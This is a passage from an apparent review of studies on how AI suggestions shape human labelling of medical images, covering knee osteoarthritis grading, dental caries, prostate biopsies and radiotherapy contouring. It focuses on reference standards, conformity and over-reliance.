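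The consensus ensembles gave the most repeatable results, which is a good reason to use them. They also came closest to the consensus labels on the test images, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy because the consensus was also a training standard. Any labeling habit shared by all five experts would pass into the consensus labels and then into the model.

### Testing against a physical measurement

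A measurement can reveal habits that a whole profession shares. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Mettes and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of deep learning-based AI models for early caries lesion detection*, trained models on X-rays of 227 extracted teeth to find early decay. They also had micro-CT scans, which show the inside of a tooth in fine three-dimensional detail. A dentist with more than 25 years of experience marked the decay on these scans, and the team projected the marks onto the X-rays.

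Other dentists marked decay on the X-rays alone, producing six more sets of labels: one from each of three individual dentists, a majority vote, a STAPLE consensus, and a consensus that dentists reached by discussion. The researchers trained one model on each of the seven sets and tested all seven models on 370 new images. They scored each model against the micro-CT labels and against labels made in the same way as its training labels. These two standards are the same for the model trained on micro-CT labels, so only the other six models' scores can be compared between standards.

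All six models agreed more with the kind of labels they were trained on than with micro-CT. The odds of agreement (the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of disagreeing) were 2.26 to 4.19 times as high with those labels. For the model trained on the consensus that dentists reached by discussion, the published figures imply agreement with that consensus on about 81% of images and with micro-CT on 72%.

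Micro-CT is a stronger test than a second panel of dentists would have been, because dentists with similar training reading the same X-rays would probably have missed much of the same decay as the model. The micro-CT labels also have errors, since one person drew them and the projection onto the X-rays was inexact, but these errors have little to do with how dentists read X-rays.

The odds ratios still overstate how much the models learned from the dentists' habits. The model trained on the discussed consensus flagged about 59 images, and about 44 of those calls were correct by either standard. Its two scores differ because micro-CT showed decay in about 134 images, while the dentists' consensus identified it in only about 100. The dentists' standard therefore counted the model as correct when it missed decay that they had also missed. The model trained on micro-CT labels did no better, finding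 29% of the decay compared with 33% for the consensus model. Much of the missed decay was probably too faint on the X-rays for any model to find.

Two other results are better evidence of learned conventions. The model trained on the third dentist's labels flagged decay in about 56 images. The dentist had also marked decay in 49 of them, but micro-CT confirmed it in only 34, so the model seems to have learned the dentist's tendency to see decay in sound teeth. None of the other five models shows a comparable gap. Also, where the consensus model correctly found decay, its outlines overlapped more with the dentists' outlines (Dice 0.74) than with those from micro-CT (0.38).

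The researchers also asked whether the choice of training labels affected agreement with micro-CT. None of the 21 comparisons between models was significant after correction for the number of tests. The smallest p-value was 0.005, against a threshold of 0.002. The study had limited power to detect such differences, so training labels may well matter more than this result suggests. Even if they don't, models with similar scores can make different errors.

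In *Artificial intelligence tools trained on human-labeled data reflect human biases*, Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues (2024) tested whether a commercial, FDA-approved tool that assigns Kellgren-Lawrence grades to knee X-rays had learned to grade left and right knees differently. They flipped each image so that a left knee looked like a right knee and vice versa, which should not change the grade. The two versions received different grades in 20 to 22% of cases in a test set of 50 patients and in 13.6% in a hospital cohort of 8,273.

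The researchers attribute this to uneven grading by the people who labelled the training data. A flip test alone can't establish that, because a network might treat the two sides differently for other reasons, such as an imbalance in its training images. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the tool and senior radiologists on the 50 patients. They also warn that uneven grading can raise a tool's score when people supply the reference, presumably because the human graders share the same unevenness.

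### Conventions of clinics and commercial products

Radiotherapy doctors outline the area to treat and the organs to protect, often with no measurement to check the outlines against. A wider target catches more stray cancer cells but exposes more healthy tissue to radiation, and clinics settle this trade-off differently. In *Prior guided deep difference meta-learner for fast adaptation to stylized segmentation*, Nguyen, Balagopal and colleagues (2025) write that a given tumour has no single correct contour. Their models for the prostate target area, the parotid (a salivary gland) and the rectum had a Dice overlap above 85% with outlines in the style of the training labels, and between 46% and 79% with outlines in six other styles.

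These low figures call for caution because the researchers simulated the three prostate styles, and the other three styles cover only part of an organ. A perfect outline of a whole organ has a Dice overlap of 67% with a label that covers half of it. It matters more that the differences between styles were regular. Given three patients outlined in a new style, an add-on network raised the overlap to between 68% and 84% without retraining.

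Real clinics show a similar pattern. *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models* (2024) covers 24 structures in the head and neck, breast and prostate. Overall, custom-trained models matched clinically approved outlines significantly better than the vendors' models. The closer match is useful to a clinic that wants less editing, but it doesn't show that the custom models' outlines are better for patients.

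Miovecz, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of three deep learning contouring models for head and neck*, compared three commercial products on 20 patients, using a senior oncologist's outlines as the reference. One product, Mirada DLCExpert, outlined the spinal cord instead of the wider canal around it, and a shorter stretch of the oesophagus than the oncologist did. Its Dice overlap with the reference was 0.57 for the spinal canal and 0.40 for the oesophagus, while its two competitors scored about 0.85. Its spinal outline covered 42% of the oncologist's, and 95% of it lay inside the oncologist's. On the five other organs it scored highest, at 0.92 against 0.84 and 0.85.

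Its lead on those five organs is less certain than it looks. The oncologist worked with the products' outlines hidden, but 49 of the 476 comparisons later turned out to involve a reference outline effectively identical to a product's, including 28 that matched Mirada's. The researchers couldn't establish how this had happened. The vendor also describes its training data only in general terms, so the link between the product's definitions and its training labels is a plausible inference.

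Two reviewers who didn't know which product had drawn each outline judged that 25% of Mirada's organ outlines needed major corrections, compared with 6% and 5% for the other two products. Outlines of the oesophagus were the worst. People can evidently spot a convention that cuts an organ short, at least when asked to grade the outline, but they may miss subtler conventions. The studies in this section show that models learn such conventions, but none measured how often annotators adopt them from a model's suggestions.

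## One set of knee X-ray decisions scored against two standards

Baltay and colleagues went further than those comparisons of models by showing people a model's suggestions and scoring the same decisions twice, once against the labels the model had learned from and once against a panel of radiologists. The suggestions clearly increased agreement with the model's training labels, but the gain in agreement with the radiologists was smaller and could have been due to chance. Much of this difference comes from doubtful knees, which have their own grade on the usual scale.

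### The Kellgren-Lawrence scale and its doubtful grade

*Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (Kellgren and Lawrence, 1957) proposed five grades for osteoarthritis on X-rays. The World Health Organization accepted the scale for population studies in 1961, according to Radiopaedia's *Kellgren and Lawrence system for classification of osteoarthritis*. X-ray readers count the disease as present at grade 2 or higher. *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016) lists the signs that they now usually associate with each grade.

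| Grade | Name | Signs on the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No narrowing of the joint space, no bony changes |
| 1 | Doubtful | Doubtful narrowing, possible bony outgrowths |
| 2 | Minimal | Definite outgrowths, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate outgrowths, definite narrowing, some hardened bone, possibly deformed bone ends |
| 4 | Severe | Large outgrowths, marked narrowing, severely hardened bone, definitely deformed bone ends |

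The upper grades matter most for treatment. RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* reports that several American health insurers pay for a knee replacement only at grade 3 or 4. A yes-or-no label depends on the lower grades, where the signs are faintest. Grade 1 means the reader is unsure whether there are any signs at all. Two readers can agree that an outgrowth is only possible and still label the knee differently, because the scale doesn't specify whether grade 1 counts as healthy.

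The wording of the scale adds to the problem, because the 1957 paper named the grades and listed the signs of osteoarthritis but never specified which signs belonged to which grade. Later publications defined grade 2 first as definite outgrowths with minimal narrowing, then as definite outgrowths with no narrowing. According to the 2016 review, Schiphof and colleagues found five versions of the scale in large population studies. Two trained readers then applied all five to the X-rays of 3,071 people. Agreement between the original version and each of the others was only moderate, with a kappa of about 0.5 after partial credit for near misses. Two competent groups of graders may therefore differ simply because they learned different versions.

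As a result, measured agreement between readers varies widely. The review cites values from 0.38 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the inconsistency especially affects neighbouring grades, and the line between healthy and diseased falls between two of these.

### How the students labelled the films

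The researchers recruited 68 Hungarian students aged 15 to 18, none with medical training, and 51 of them completed both sessions. The study had students label the same 50 knee X-rays twice, at least 28 days apart, once with suggestions and once without. A random draw decided which session came first. This crossover design lets researchers compare each student's answers with and without suggestions. In the session with suggestions, students gave two answers for each X-ray, one before the suggestion appeared and one after.

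The films came from a public repository of images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of knees. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on other films from the same repository. They counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as diseased, and left out grade 1. They chose the 50 test films so that the network would match the repository's label on 35, miss disease on eight, and report disease on seven healthy ones. They copied this sampling from a study of DANNY, a labelling tool for non-experts. They wanted a model good enough to influence people but wrong often enough to show whether people would follow its mistakes.

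The students saw the model's verdict, a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, and a confidence figure. This figure measured how far the model's probability was from an even split, so a 60% probability of disease appeared as 20% confidence. A student could easily have read this as a 20% chance that the model was right, and the researchers didn't test how students understood it.

### How the panel graded them again

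The researchers commissioned the second standard after a preliminary analysis had found films on which the repository's labels, the model and the students' collective answers disagreed systematically. Because of this timing, and because the study was not registered in advance, the results could have influenced some of the researchers' choices. They could not have influenced the panel's grades, since its members did not see the repository's labels, the model's output, the students' answers or, at first, one another's grades.

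The panel consisted of one certified radiologist and two residents (doctors still in specialist training). They graded the 50 films along with ten others, chosen to include many grade 1 knees so that the panel would not think only in terms of yes or no. Another resident led the meeting where they settled their disagreements.

| Repository label | Panel: healthy (0) | Panel: doubtful (1) | Panel: diseased (2 or more) |
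|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 25 films | 6 | 14 | 5 |
| Diseased, 25 films | 0 | 9 | 16 |

The panel changed the status of 28 films, but only five went from one side to the other. The remaining 23 became indeterminate.

That number probably overstates how differently the two groups of graders read knee X-rays. The researchers had excluded every film that the repository graded 1, so each grade of 1 from the panel counted as a change, and no film could move out of grade 1. Even if the panel had shared all the habits of the repository's graders, ordinary inconsistency would still have put some films in grade 1.

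### The gain under each standard

Measured against the repository's labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% without suggestions to 65.3% with them. The main analysis expresses this as an odds ratio of 1.23, since the odds of a correct answer rose from 1.53 to 1.88. Chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.002). Measured against the panel, on the 27 films it could place, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, with an odds ratio of 1.16 (p = 0.178).

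Baltay and colleagues also ran the comparison on other combinations of films and labels. The last column of the table gives over-reliance as a share of aided decisions. The over-reliance figures for the 23 indeterminate films and the last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| Answer key | Films scored | Odds ratio | p | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | All 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 | 15.6% |
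| Repository | 23 indeterminate | 1.37 | <0.001 | 20.5% |
| Repository | 27 clear | 1.14 | 0.087 | 11.4% |
| Panel | 27 clear | 1.16 | 0.178 | 7.8% |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 | 13.9% |
| Panel, grade 1 counted as diseased | All 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 | 20.9% |

The main contrast, between the first and fourth rows, is weaker than it looks from the two p-values, because one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that two effects differ. The 95% confidence intervals are 1.08 to 1.40 for the repository estimate and 0.93 to 1.45 for the panel estimate, and each interval contains the other estimate. Two simpler tests also found a significant gain against the panel, one comparing each student's accuracy in the two sessions (p = 0.037) and the other comparing first and final answers within the aided session (p = 0.046).

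Raw accuracy is also a poor measure on the panel's 27 films, because 21 of them show disease. A student who answered "diseased" every time would score 77.8%, about as well as the students did. On balanced accuracy, which gives the healthy and diseased groups equal weight, the gain was nearly the same against both standards, at 4.9 points for the repository and 4.6 for the panel. However, the gain against the panel comes mostly from the six healthy films, which are too few to support much of a conclusion in either direction. The model labelled all six correctly, and students' accuracy on them rose from 72.9% to 81.4%, while their accuracy on the 21 diseased films rose by less than a point.

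The students' first answers in the aided session and their answers in the unaided session were both 60.4% accurate by the repository's labels, so the checklist of features they filled in beforehand didn't produce the repository gain. Careless work in the unaided session doesn't explain the gain either. The students spent less than three seconds on 479 of the 2,550 unaided decisions, but leaving those out made the estimated benefit larger, because students had mostly rushed the easy films.

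Students did worse in their second session than in their first when scored against the panel's labels (odds ratio 0.76), but equally well in both when scored against the repository's labels. Adjusting for session order moved the panel estimate only slightly, to 1.19 (p = 0.101).

### Where the gain came from

The first answers allow a closer look, since they show which decisions students changed after seeing the model's verdict.

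| Answer key | Films | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 23 indeterminate | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| Repository | 27 clear | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| Panel | 27 clear | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

Scored against the repository's labels, students gained 125 correct decisions, 90 of them on films that the panel could not classify. Dropping those films reduces the gain from 4.9 points to 2.5. Scoring the remaining 27 films against the panel's labels instead reduces it to 1.5. Most of the difference between the two standards therefore comes from which films were scored, and a smaller part comes from the panel disagreeing with the repository. This disagreement matters even less in the comparison between sessions, where the odds ratio for the 27 films is about the same under both sets of labels.

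Five films are disputed in the strict sense, being labeled healthy in the repository but diseased by the panel. On the clear films, students' net gain was 35 decisions when scored against the repository's labels and 21 against the panel's. Each changed decision on a disputed film raises one score and lowers the other, so the net movement on those films is half the difference. Students therefore moved toward the repository by seven decisions out of 255, even though the model's suggestions matched the panel's labels on three of the five films. Seven decisions on five films are far too few to show or rule out a pull toward the repository's errors.

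The indeterminate films are better evidence of a pull. The published counts imply that the students matched the repository on about 44% of these decisions in their first answers and about 51% in their final answers. The model matched it on 15 of the 23 films, or 65%. On the clear films, the model and the students' first answers both matched the repository about three-quarters of the time, so on average the model offered little improvement in agreement.

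The students were selective on indeterminate films too. If every change was toward the model, they accepted about 26% of the suggestions that would make them agree with the repository and 13% of those that would make them disagree with it. The model's displayed confidence may have guided them. Or the films may contain some trace of what the repository's graders saw, which the students noticed after seeing the model's suggestion. If so, the repository's labels on doubtful knees reflect more than arbitrary habit. The published analysis doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

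### Forcing doubtful knees into a class

Leaving out 23 of 50 films is drastic, so Baltay and colleagues also scored all 50, counting grade 1 as either healthy or diseased. The benefit disappeared when grade 1 counted as healthy (odds ratio 1.02) and was small and not significant when it counted as diseased (1.11). They regard these analyses as the direct test of relabelling because only the labels change, not the films.

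The two analyses show that the repository result is fragile, but they don't set upper and lower limits on the true effect. Each puts all 23 doubtful knees in the same class. On those films, any change of answer that adds a point under one rule takes a point away under the other, so the scoring rules themselves make the two results partly mirror each other. The doubtful knees are more likely a mixture, some with early disease and some without. The repository labels 14 of them healthy and nine diseased. Scoring the 23 films by those labels and the other 27 by the panel's would give a gain of 4.4 points, nearly as large as the original 4.9. A different mixture could turn the gain into a loss, and neither group of graders has established which of the 23 knees are diseased.

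### Over-reliance and personality

Over-reliance fell from 15.6% under the repository's labels to 7.8% under the panel's. Again, the drop has two parts. Restricting the repository's labels to the 27 clear films lowers the figure to 11.4%, and switching those films to the panel's labels lowers it to 7.8%. The second part comes entirely from the five disputed films. The model had classified three of them as diseased, and the students had agreed with it 101 times. Switching to the panel's labels changes those agreements from over-reliant to correct. The model had classified the other two films as free of disease, and the switch changes 51 agreements on them from correct to over-reliant.

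The type of error also changes. On the clear films scored by the panel, every case of over-reliance involved a student accepting the model's wrong suggestion that a diseased knee was healthy. Students could not have accepted a false alarm, because the model made no mistakes on the six healthy films. Of the 354 cases of over-reliance that Baltay and colleagues found when they counted grade 1 as healthy, 247 were accepted false alarms, whereas all 533 cases were missed disease when they counted it as diseased. They conclude that the rule for grade 1 determines the direction of the errors, and they do not treat that direction as a finding about behaviour.

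These percentages include cases where a student had already given the wrong answer before seeing the model give the same one, so they don't measure how often the model misled anyone. By the repository's labels, there were about 398 such agreements, but students switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 59 times. By the panel's labels, there were 107 agreements and 40 switches. Most of what the study calls over-reliance therefore consists of errors that the student and the model made separately. However, the model's agreement may have stopped some students from reconsidering a mistake, so its influence could be larger than the number of switches.

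The choice of standard also changed a secondary result, the association between personality and accuracy. The students had filled in a questionnaire on five broad traits. Under the repository's labels, more extraverted students were less accurate (odds ratio 0.89, p = 0.016 after correction for the number of traits tested). Under the panel's labels, that association reversed and was no longer significant. Neuroticism, a tendency to worry and doubt, was associated with slightly lower accuracy under the repository's labels and higher accuracy under the panel's, though this result was not significant after the correction (p = 0.090).

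One link held under the panel's labels, where more neurotic students were less often over-reliant (a correlation of −0.39). Baltay and colleagues draw no conclusion about personality from it, because they had predicted the opposite and because neuroticism was more closely associated with accuracy when students worked without the model (0.31) than with it (0.14). They present the reversals as a warning about small exploratory analyses.

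The change of films may explain this, but the researchers didn't test it. Calling every film diseased would be correct for 78% of the panel's 27 films and 50% of the repository's 50. A trait associated only with reporting disease more often could therefore look helpful under the panel's standard and useless under the repository's.

### Whether the panel is a better standard

Baltay and colleagues describe their panel's consensus as a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement over the repository. But they also call it the "Platinum Standard", which encourages a mistake readers could easily make, treating the panel as correct and the repository as wrong.

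The panel's members agreed poorly before their discussion. Fleiss' kappa was 0.18 on the five grades and 0.38 on the split between healthy and diseased. These figures are much lower than the earlier values of up to 0.89, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the earlier studies mostly used measures that give credit for near misses, and the panel's grades were within one step of each other 84% of the time. The set also had many borderline knees, which would lower anyone's agreement. On the 27 clear films, kappa for the healthy/diseased split was 0.52, but this overstates the panel's agreement because it leaves out the films the members found hardest.

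The panel also followed no fixed rule in its discussion, so some films with identical sets of first grades received different final grades. Five films moved from healthy to diseased and none moved back, but that count depends on a few such decisions. Even taken at face value, a split of five to none has a p-value of 0.063. The comparison was also uneven, because all 25 of the repository's healthy films were next to the borderline, while ten of its diseased films were at grade 3 or 4 and very unlikely to cross it.

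The panel may have been stricter. Its members gave an average grade of 1.43, compared with 1.22 in the repository. A stricter standard would be enough to move films from healthy to doubtful or diseased without either side making a mistake.

The public repository's labels probably also came from expert consensus. *H1-antihistamines are associated with lower prevalence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, a study that uses the Initiative's data, reports that three readers at Boston University graded the X-rays centrally. When readers disagreed about whether a knee had the disease, a panel of three decided, and two of the three had to agree. If the repository carries these central grades, the experiment compared one expert consensus with another, and the second included two doctors in training.

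Outside specialists have differed from the Initiative's grades before. Health Imaging's *Neural network stages knee osteoarthritis on x-rays better than MSK radiologists* compares a network trained on the Initiative's grades with two radiologists who specialised in bones and joints. On 50 films, the network matched those grades 66% of the time and the radiologists 60%, a difference of three films. Because only the network had learned from the grades used for scoring, the test could not support the headline's claim that it stages osteoarthritis better than the radiologists.

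Evidence from inside the joint would be a stronger check than a third panel. The 2016 review cites a study that compared Kellgren-Lawrence grades with cartilage damage seen through a surgical camera. For ordinary front-view X-rays, the correlation was only 0.30. A panel could therefore apply the scale perfectly and its grades could still be a weak guide to the condition of the knee.

### What the suggestions did to the labels

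Baltay and colleagues warn in their introduction that a repository may often label diseased knees as healthy, and that a model trained on it will then miss the same disease. Their data don't support this account for these 50 films. The model's readings matched the repository's labels less often on the films whose status the panel changed than on the rest, and the researchers reject a shared tendency to miss disease in this set. But they could hardly have tested for one thoroughly, because they fixed the number and type of the model's errors when they chose the films. An unselected set might well have given a different result.

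The experiment shows that the choice of standard can change the conclusions of a study of suggestions. With the same students, films and model output, the suggestions had a clear benefit under one set of labels and an uncertain one under another, and even the associations with personality reversed. The suggestions also moved these students toward the repository's labels on unclear films: 116 decisions changed toward those labels and 26 changed away from them, a difference that chance variation among decisions can't plausibly explain.

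This result is less certain for other films, because the main analysis accounts for each student giving many answers but not for all the students judging the same films. The 142 changes on unclear knees come from only 23 films, and a few of those films could account for most of the changes. The p-value of 0.046 for the gain against the panel is probably too low for the same reason. Baltay and colleagues leave for future work an analysis that treats both students and films as samples. They also couldn't rule out that some of the model's training films showed knees of the same people as the test films.

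The study doesn't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. On the 27 clear films, the students' answers improved slightly by both standards. On the other 23, the panel recorded only that it could not tell, so a student who switched from "diseased" to "healthy" moved neither toward nor away from the panel's view. The student may have picked up an arbitrary habit of the repository's graders or learned to read a faint sign correctly. Later X-rays could help distinguish these explanations, because the Initiative took new films of its participants every year. Researchers could check which of the 23 knees later developed definite outgrowths and whether the students had moved toward the right answer.

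## Other medical studies of aided grading and outlining

High-school students may follow a model more readily than doctors would. Several other studies gave suggestions to practising doctors or clinical research staff, but nearly all scored the results against a single reference standard. The source of that standard therefore largely determines what each study can show about conformity.

### Prostate biopsies graded by two groups of experts

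Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the patterns its glands form under the microscope. In biopsies, they number these patterns from 3 to 5, and the Gleason score is usually the sum of the numbers for the two most common patterns. The scores are sorted into five grade groups, and pathologists often disagree about which group to assign.

In *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists* (Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues, 2020), 14 pathologists and residents from eight countries graded biopsies with and without a model developed at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The model coloured each cancerous gland by pattern and proposed a grade group for the whole biopsy.

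The first reference standard was the developers' own and consisted of grades that three specialists agreed on for biopsies from the Radboud hospital that the team had held back from training. The second came from outside the team, from 24 international experts who in 2015 graded a set of biopsies called Imagebase from photographs. The developers ran their model on these biopsies without retraining it. The table gives median kappas, weighted to penalize large errors more than near misses.

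| | Developers' standard | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies scored | 100 | 87 |
| Pathologists unaided | 0.799 | 0.733 |
| Pathologists aided | 0.872 | 0.786 |
| Model alone | 0.854 | 0.748 |
| p-value for the gain | 0.019 | 0.003 |

The suggestions still helped under the second standard, though the gain shrank from 0.073 to 0.053. That drop doesn't measure conformity, because the two standards covered different biopsies. The second set also left less room to improve, since the experts' average agreement with one another was only 0.819, compared with 0.925 for the three specialists. In both tests, the suggestions closed roughly 60% of the gap between the pathologists' unaided score and the experts' agreement with one another. This is good evidence that most of the benefit wasn't specific to the developers' standard, although specialists in both groups may share conventions that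 neither test could detect.

The individual results on the developers' standard fit the simple adoption formula, in which people gain only if the model matches the standard better than they do. Nine of the ten pathologists who had scored below the model improved, and none of the four who had scored above it did. But if pathologists adopted good and bad suggestions at the same rate, the aided score would fall between the unaided score and the model's, whereas the aided median was higher than both in each test. The pathologists may have chosen the better suggestions, or their errors and the model's may have partly cancelled out.

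Practice is a third possible explanation for the gain, since everyone graded unaided first. To test this, the researchers added 60 biopsies that the pathologists saw only in the aided session, and the median kappa on these was 0.910. This check is weak because the new biopsies were probably easier (the model also did better on them, at 0.905) and there were no unaided grades to compare. The lack of feedback between sessions and a similar gain on new cases six months later are better evidence against a practice effect.

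### Knee films graded by separate specialists

A later knee study had only one reference standard, but its design was better for ruling out practice effects. In *Interobserver Agreement and Performance of Concurrent AI Assistance for Radiographic Evaluation* (2024), 11 radiologists and orthopaedic doctors graded 225 X-rays from three European hospitals on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. Under the trial's protocol, *AutoRayValid-RBknee* (2022), each reader had help from RBknee, a commercial tool, on half the X-rays in the first session and on the other half at least four weeks later.

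Three specialist consultants set the reference by majority vote without seeing the tool's output. They had also prepared an atlas of example films for the readers, so the two groups weren't entirely separate. Readers had the atlas both with and without the tool, so it can't explain a difference between the two conditions, but it may have brought all the readers closer to the consultants' conventions. The tool's maker, Radiobotics, sponsored the trial.

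Three of the six junior readers improved, from 0.81 to 0.88, from 0.76 to 0.86 and from 0.89 to 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study reports no improvement for senior readers, but agreement rose at every level of experience. Board-certified radiologists who used the tool agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.84 among the consultants who set the standard. The consultants had worked without the tool, so the shared suggestions are a likely reason for the difference.

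According to RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the study, the form already contained the tool's grade, so readers could accept it by leaving it there. RSNA links about a third of the inaccurate grades to automation bias after a wrong suggestion.

### Missed cancers in laryngeal biopsies

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, looked more closely at what happens when a model is wrong. Eight pathologists classified 115 biopsies of the larynx and nearby throat as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive cancer. Dysplasia is abnormal tissue that may become cancerous. The pathologists read every slide with and without the model, in random order and at least two weeks apart.

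Two specialists who weren't among the eight set the reference, first separately and then by discussion. The slides came from the same Paris hospital as the 1,949 used for training. The paper doesn't specify who labelled the training slides, so the model and the reference may both reflect some of that hospital's conventions.

The published figures imply that the pathologists' accuracy rose from about 64% to 69%, while the model's was 64%. The model missed six of the 39 cancers, and eight pathologists read each of those six with its help, for a total of 48 aided readings. The pathologists found the cancer in 29 of these readings and missed it in 19. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer when working without the model.

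These five readings are the study's best evidence of harm, but they don't prove that the model caused each error. Pathologists sometimes change their minds about a slide without any suggestion, and nobody read the slides twice unaided to measure how often. The suggestions also helped prevent more misses than they likely caused. Across all 312 readings of cancer slides, misses fell from about 54 to 35.

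The interface showed that the model's confidence in its diagnosis was low on all six slides. The less experienced pathologists sometimes accepted the diagnosis anyway and called a cancer low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue. Two specialists also missed a cancer, but they chose high-grade dysplasia, which is a less dangerous mistake. The researchers suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions, since written and spoken instructions hadn't been enough.

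The pathologists who followed the model were probably adopting its mistakes on difficult images rather than a convention it had learned from its training labels. Most of the six slides had been cut at an awkward angle or had crushed tissue, and one showed cancer beneath a normal surface.

### Suggestions and answer keys from the same source

In *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided system for knee osteoarthritis assessment* (Smolle, Goetz and colleagues, 2022), three experienced orthopaedic surgeons received suggestions from a program called KOALA. The test films, the reference grades and KOALA's training films all came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the American collection that also supplied the student study. No patient appeared in both the training and test films, but the reference grades still followed the standard used to train KOALA.

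Against that standard, the surgeons' accuracy at detecting osteoarthritis rose from 76% to 82%. The whole gain came from knees that the Initiative had graded 0 or 1. The surgeons called 35% of these diseased without the program and 12% with it. The share of diseased knees they detected fell from 83% to 78%, according to the published table, although the abstract reports a rise.

Smolle and colleagues argue that anchoring played only a minor part. They write that the surgeons had been trained to assess the films objectively and that most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. They add that the surgeons scored better than the program, whereas merely following it would have given them the same score.

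The last argument would rule out wholesale copying, but anchoring is usually a partial pull, which is compatible with beating the model. Anchoring could also explain the fall in false alarms if the surgeons had a lower threshold for disease than the Initiative's graders and the program moved them toward the graders' threshold. Smolle and colleagues suggest that specialists rely on long experience while the Initiative enforced the scale's definitions, so the surgeons may have started with different conventions. An independent panel would have had to grade the same 115 films to show whether the surgeons' new answers were better or only closer to the Initiative's. The surgeons also worked unaided first, so practice may have contributed to the change.

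Patients' symptoms can be used to check knee grades without relying on anyone's X-ray labels. Neubauer, Moser and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial-Intelligence-Aided Radiographic Diagnostic of Knee Osteoarthritis* that knee ratings made with AI help were more closely associated with clinical findings. Copying an arbitrary grading habit would be unlikely to produce that result, so AI suggestions may improve knee grading as well as increase conformity.

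Suggestions from a general language model have a different connection to the reference labels. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system built on GPT-4.1-mini that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in doctors' notes. The researchers didn't train the model on their own labels, but they wrote the annotation rules, used them to produce the reference labels, and adjusted the system's instructions using 26 notes they had labelled. The suggestions and the reference labels were therefore based on some of the same rules.

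Seventeen research staff each labelled 20 notes, half of them with the system's labels already filled in. They recorded whether each of six side effects was present, how severe it was, whether the doctor blamed the immunotherapy for it, and how certain the doctor was. The order of the two methods and the notes assigned to each were random.

The median time per note fell from 7.1 to 4.0 minutes. The number of notes with all six current severity grades correct rose from 33 to 44 of 170, which was only just significant (p = 0.045). Scored label by label, accuracy on severity rose from 80% to 84%, but only eight of the 14 people whose accuracy changed did better, which could easily be chance. Accuracy improved more clearly, from 86% to 93%, on whether the doctor had blamed the immunotherapy. That question may require less judgement, since the note should state the answer.

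### Outlines that moved away from the reference

Suggestions can make experts' outlines more alike while making them match a study's reference outlines less closely. Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, had two radiation oncologists outline the prostate and nearby organs on CT scans. Two months later, the same oncologists corrected outlines from Limbus, a commercial program. A radiologist and two radiation oncologists then agreed on reference outlines. The table gives the average Dice overlap with that reference for 25 patients.

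| Structure | Program alone | First oncologist, unaided → aided | Second oncologist, unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate (target) | 0.74 | 0.85 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.91 → 0.94 |

On the prostate, both oncologists did significantly worse with the program's help. Their scores moved about a third of the way from their unaided level to the program's. On the bladder, where the program did at least as well as they did, its suggestions did not lower their scores. The adoption formula predicts this pattern. In the 15 patients used to measure agreement, the overlap between the two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89 with the program's help.

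The corrected outlines also consistently made the middle of the prostate too small, whereas the oncologists' unaided outlines tended to make it too large. Random editing errors wouldn't usually produce such a regular difference, so the oncologists probably left part of the program's border in place.

Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists either showed automation bias or saw the flaws and judged the outlines good enough to use, which would be a reasonable way to save time. The researchers made a new treatment plan for each set of outlines, and every plan met the hospital's dose limits, which gives the second explanation some support. They didn't interview or time the oncologists, so they couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

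The paper doesn't specify whether the two oncologists on the reference panel were the same two who took part in the experiment. If they were, the reference would resemble their unaided outlines, and some of the apparent harm would come from the choice of panel. The paper also doesn't identify who drew the outlines Limbus was trained on, so the fault in the middle of the prostate could be a convention in those outlines or the program's own error.

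The other outlining study, *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy* (Chung, Chang and Kim, 2023), trained a model on scans of 165 patients with cervical cancer, all outlined by one oncologist. Ten oncologists from six institutions outlined another scan, first from scratch and then starting from the model's outlines. The reference was an outline of that scan by the same oncologist who had made all the training labels.

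The suggestions mostly brought the ten participants' outlines closer to the reference. The average Dice overlap rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and for the heads of the thigh bones it rose from 0.69 to 0.91. Overlap also rose for all three target areas, even though all but one of the participants said these differed from the ones their own institution would draw. Because the reference was one person's outline, these gains can't show whether the aided outlines would be better for the patient.

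Overlap instead fell for the liver (from 0.95 to 0.94), the right kidney (from 0.94 to 0.90) and the left kidney (from 0.93 to 0.89). These lower figures are almost the same as the model's scores on a separate set of 15 scans (0.94, 0.90 and 0.90), which suggests that most participants left its outlines unchanged.

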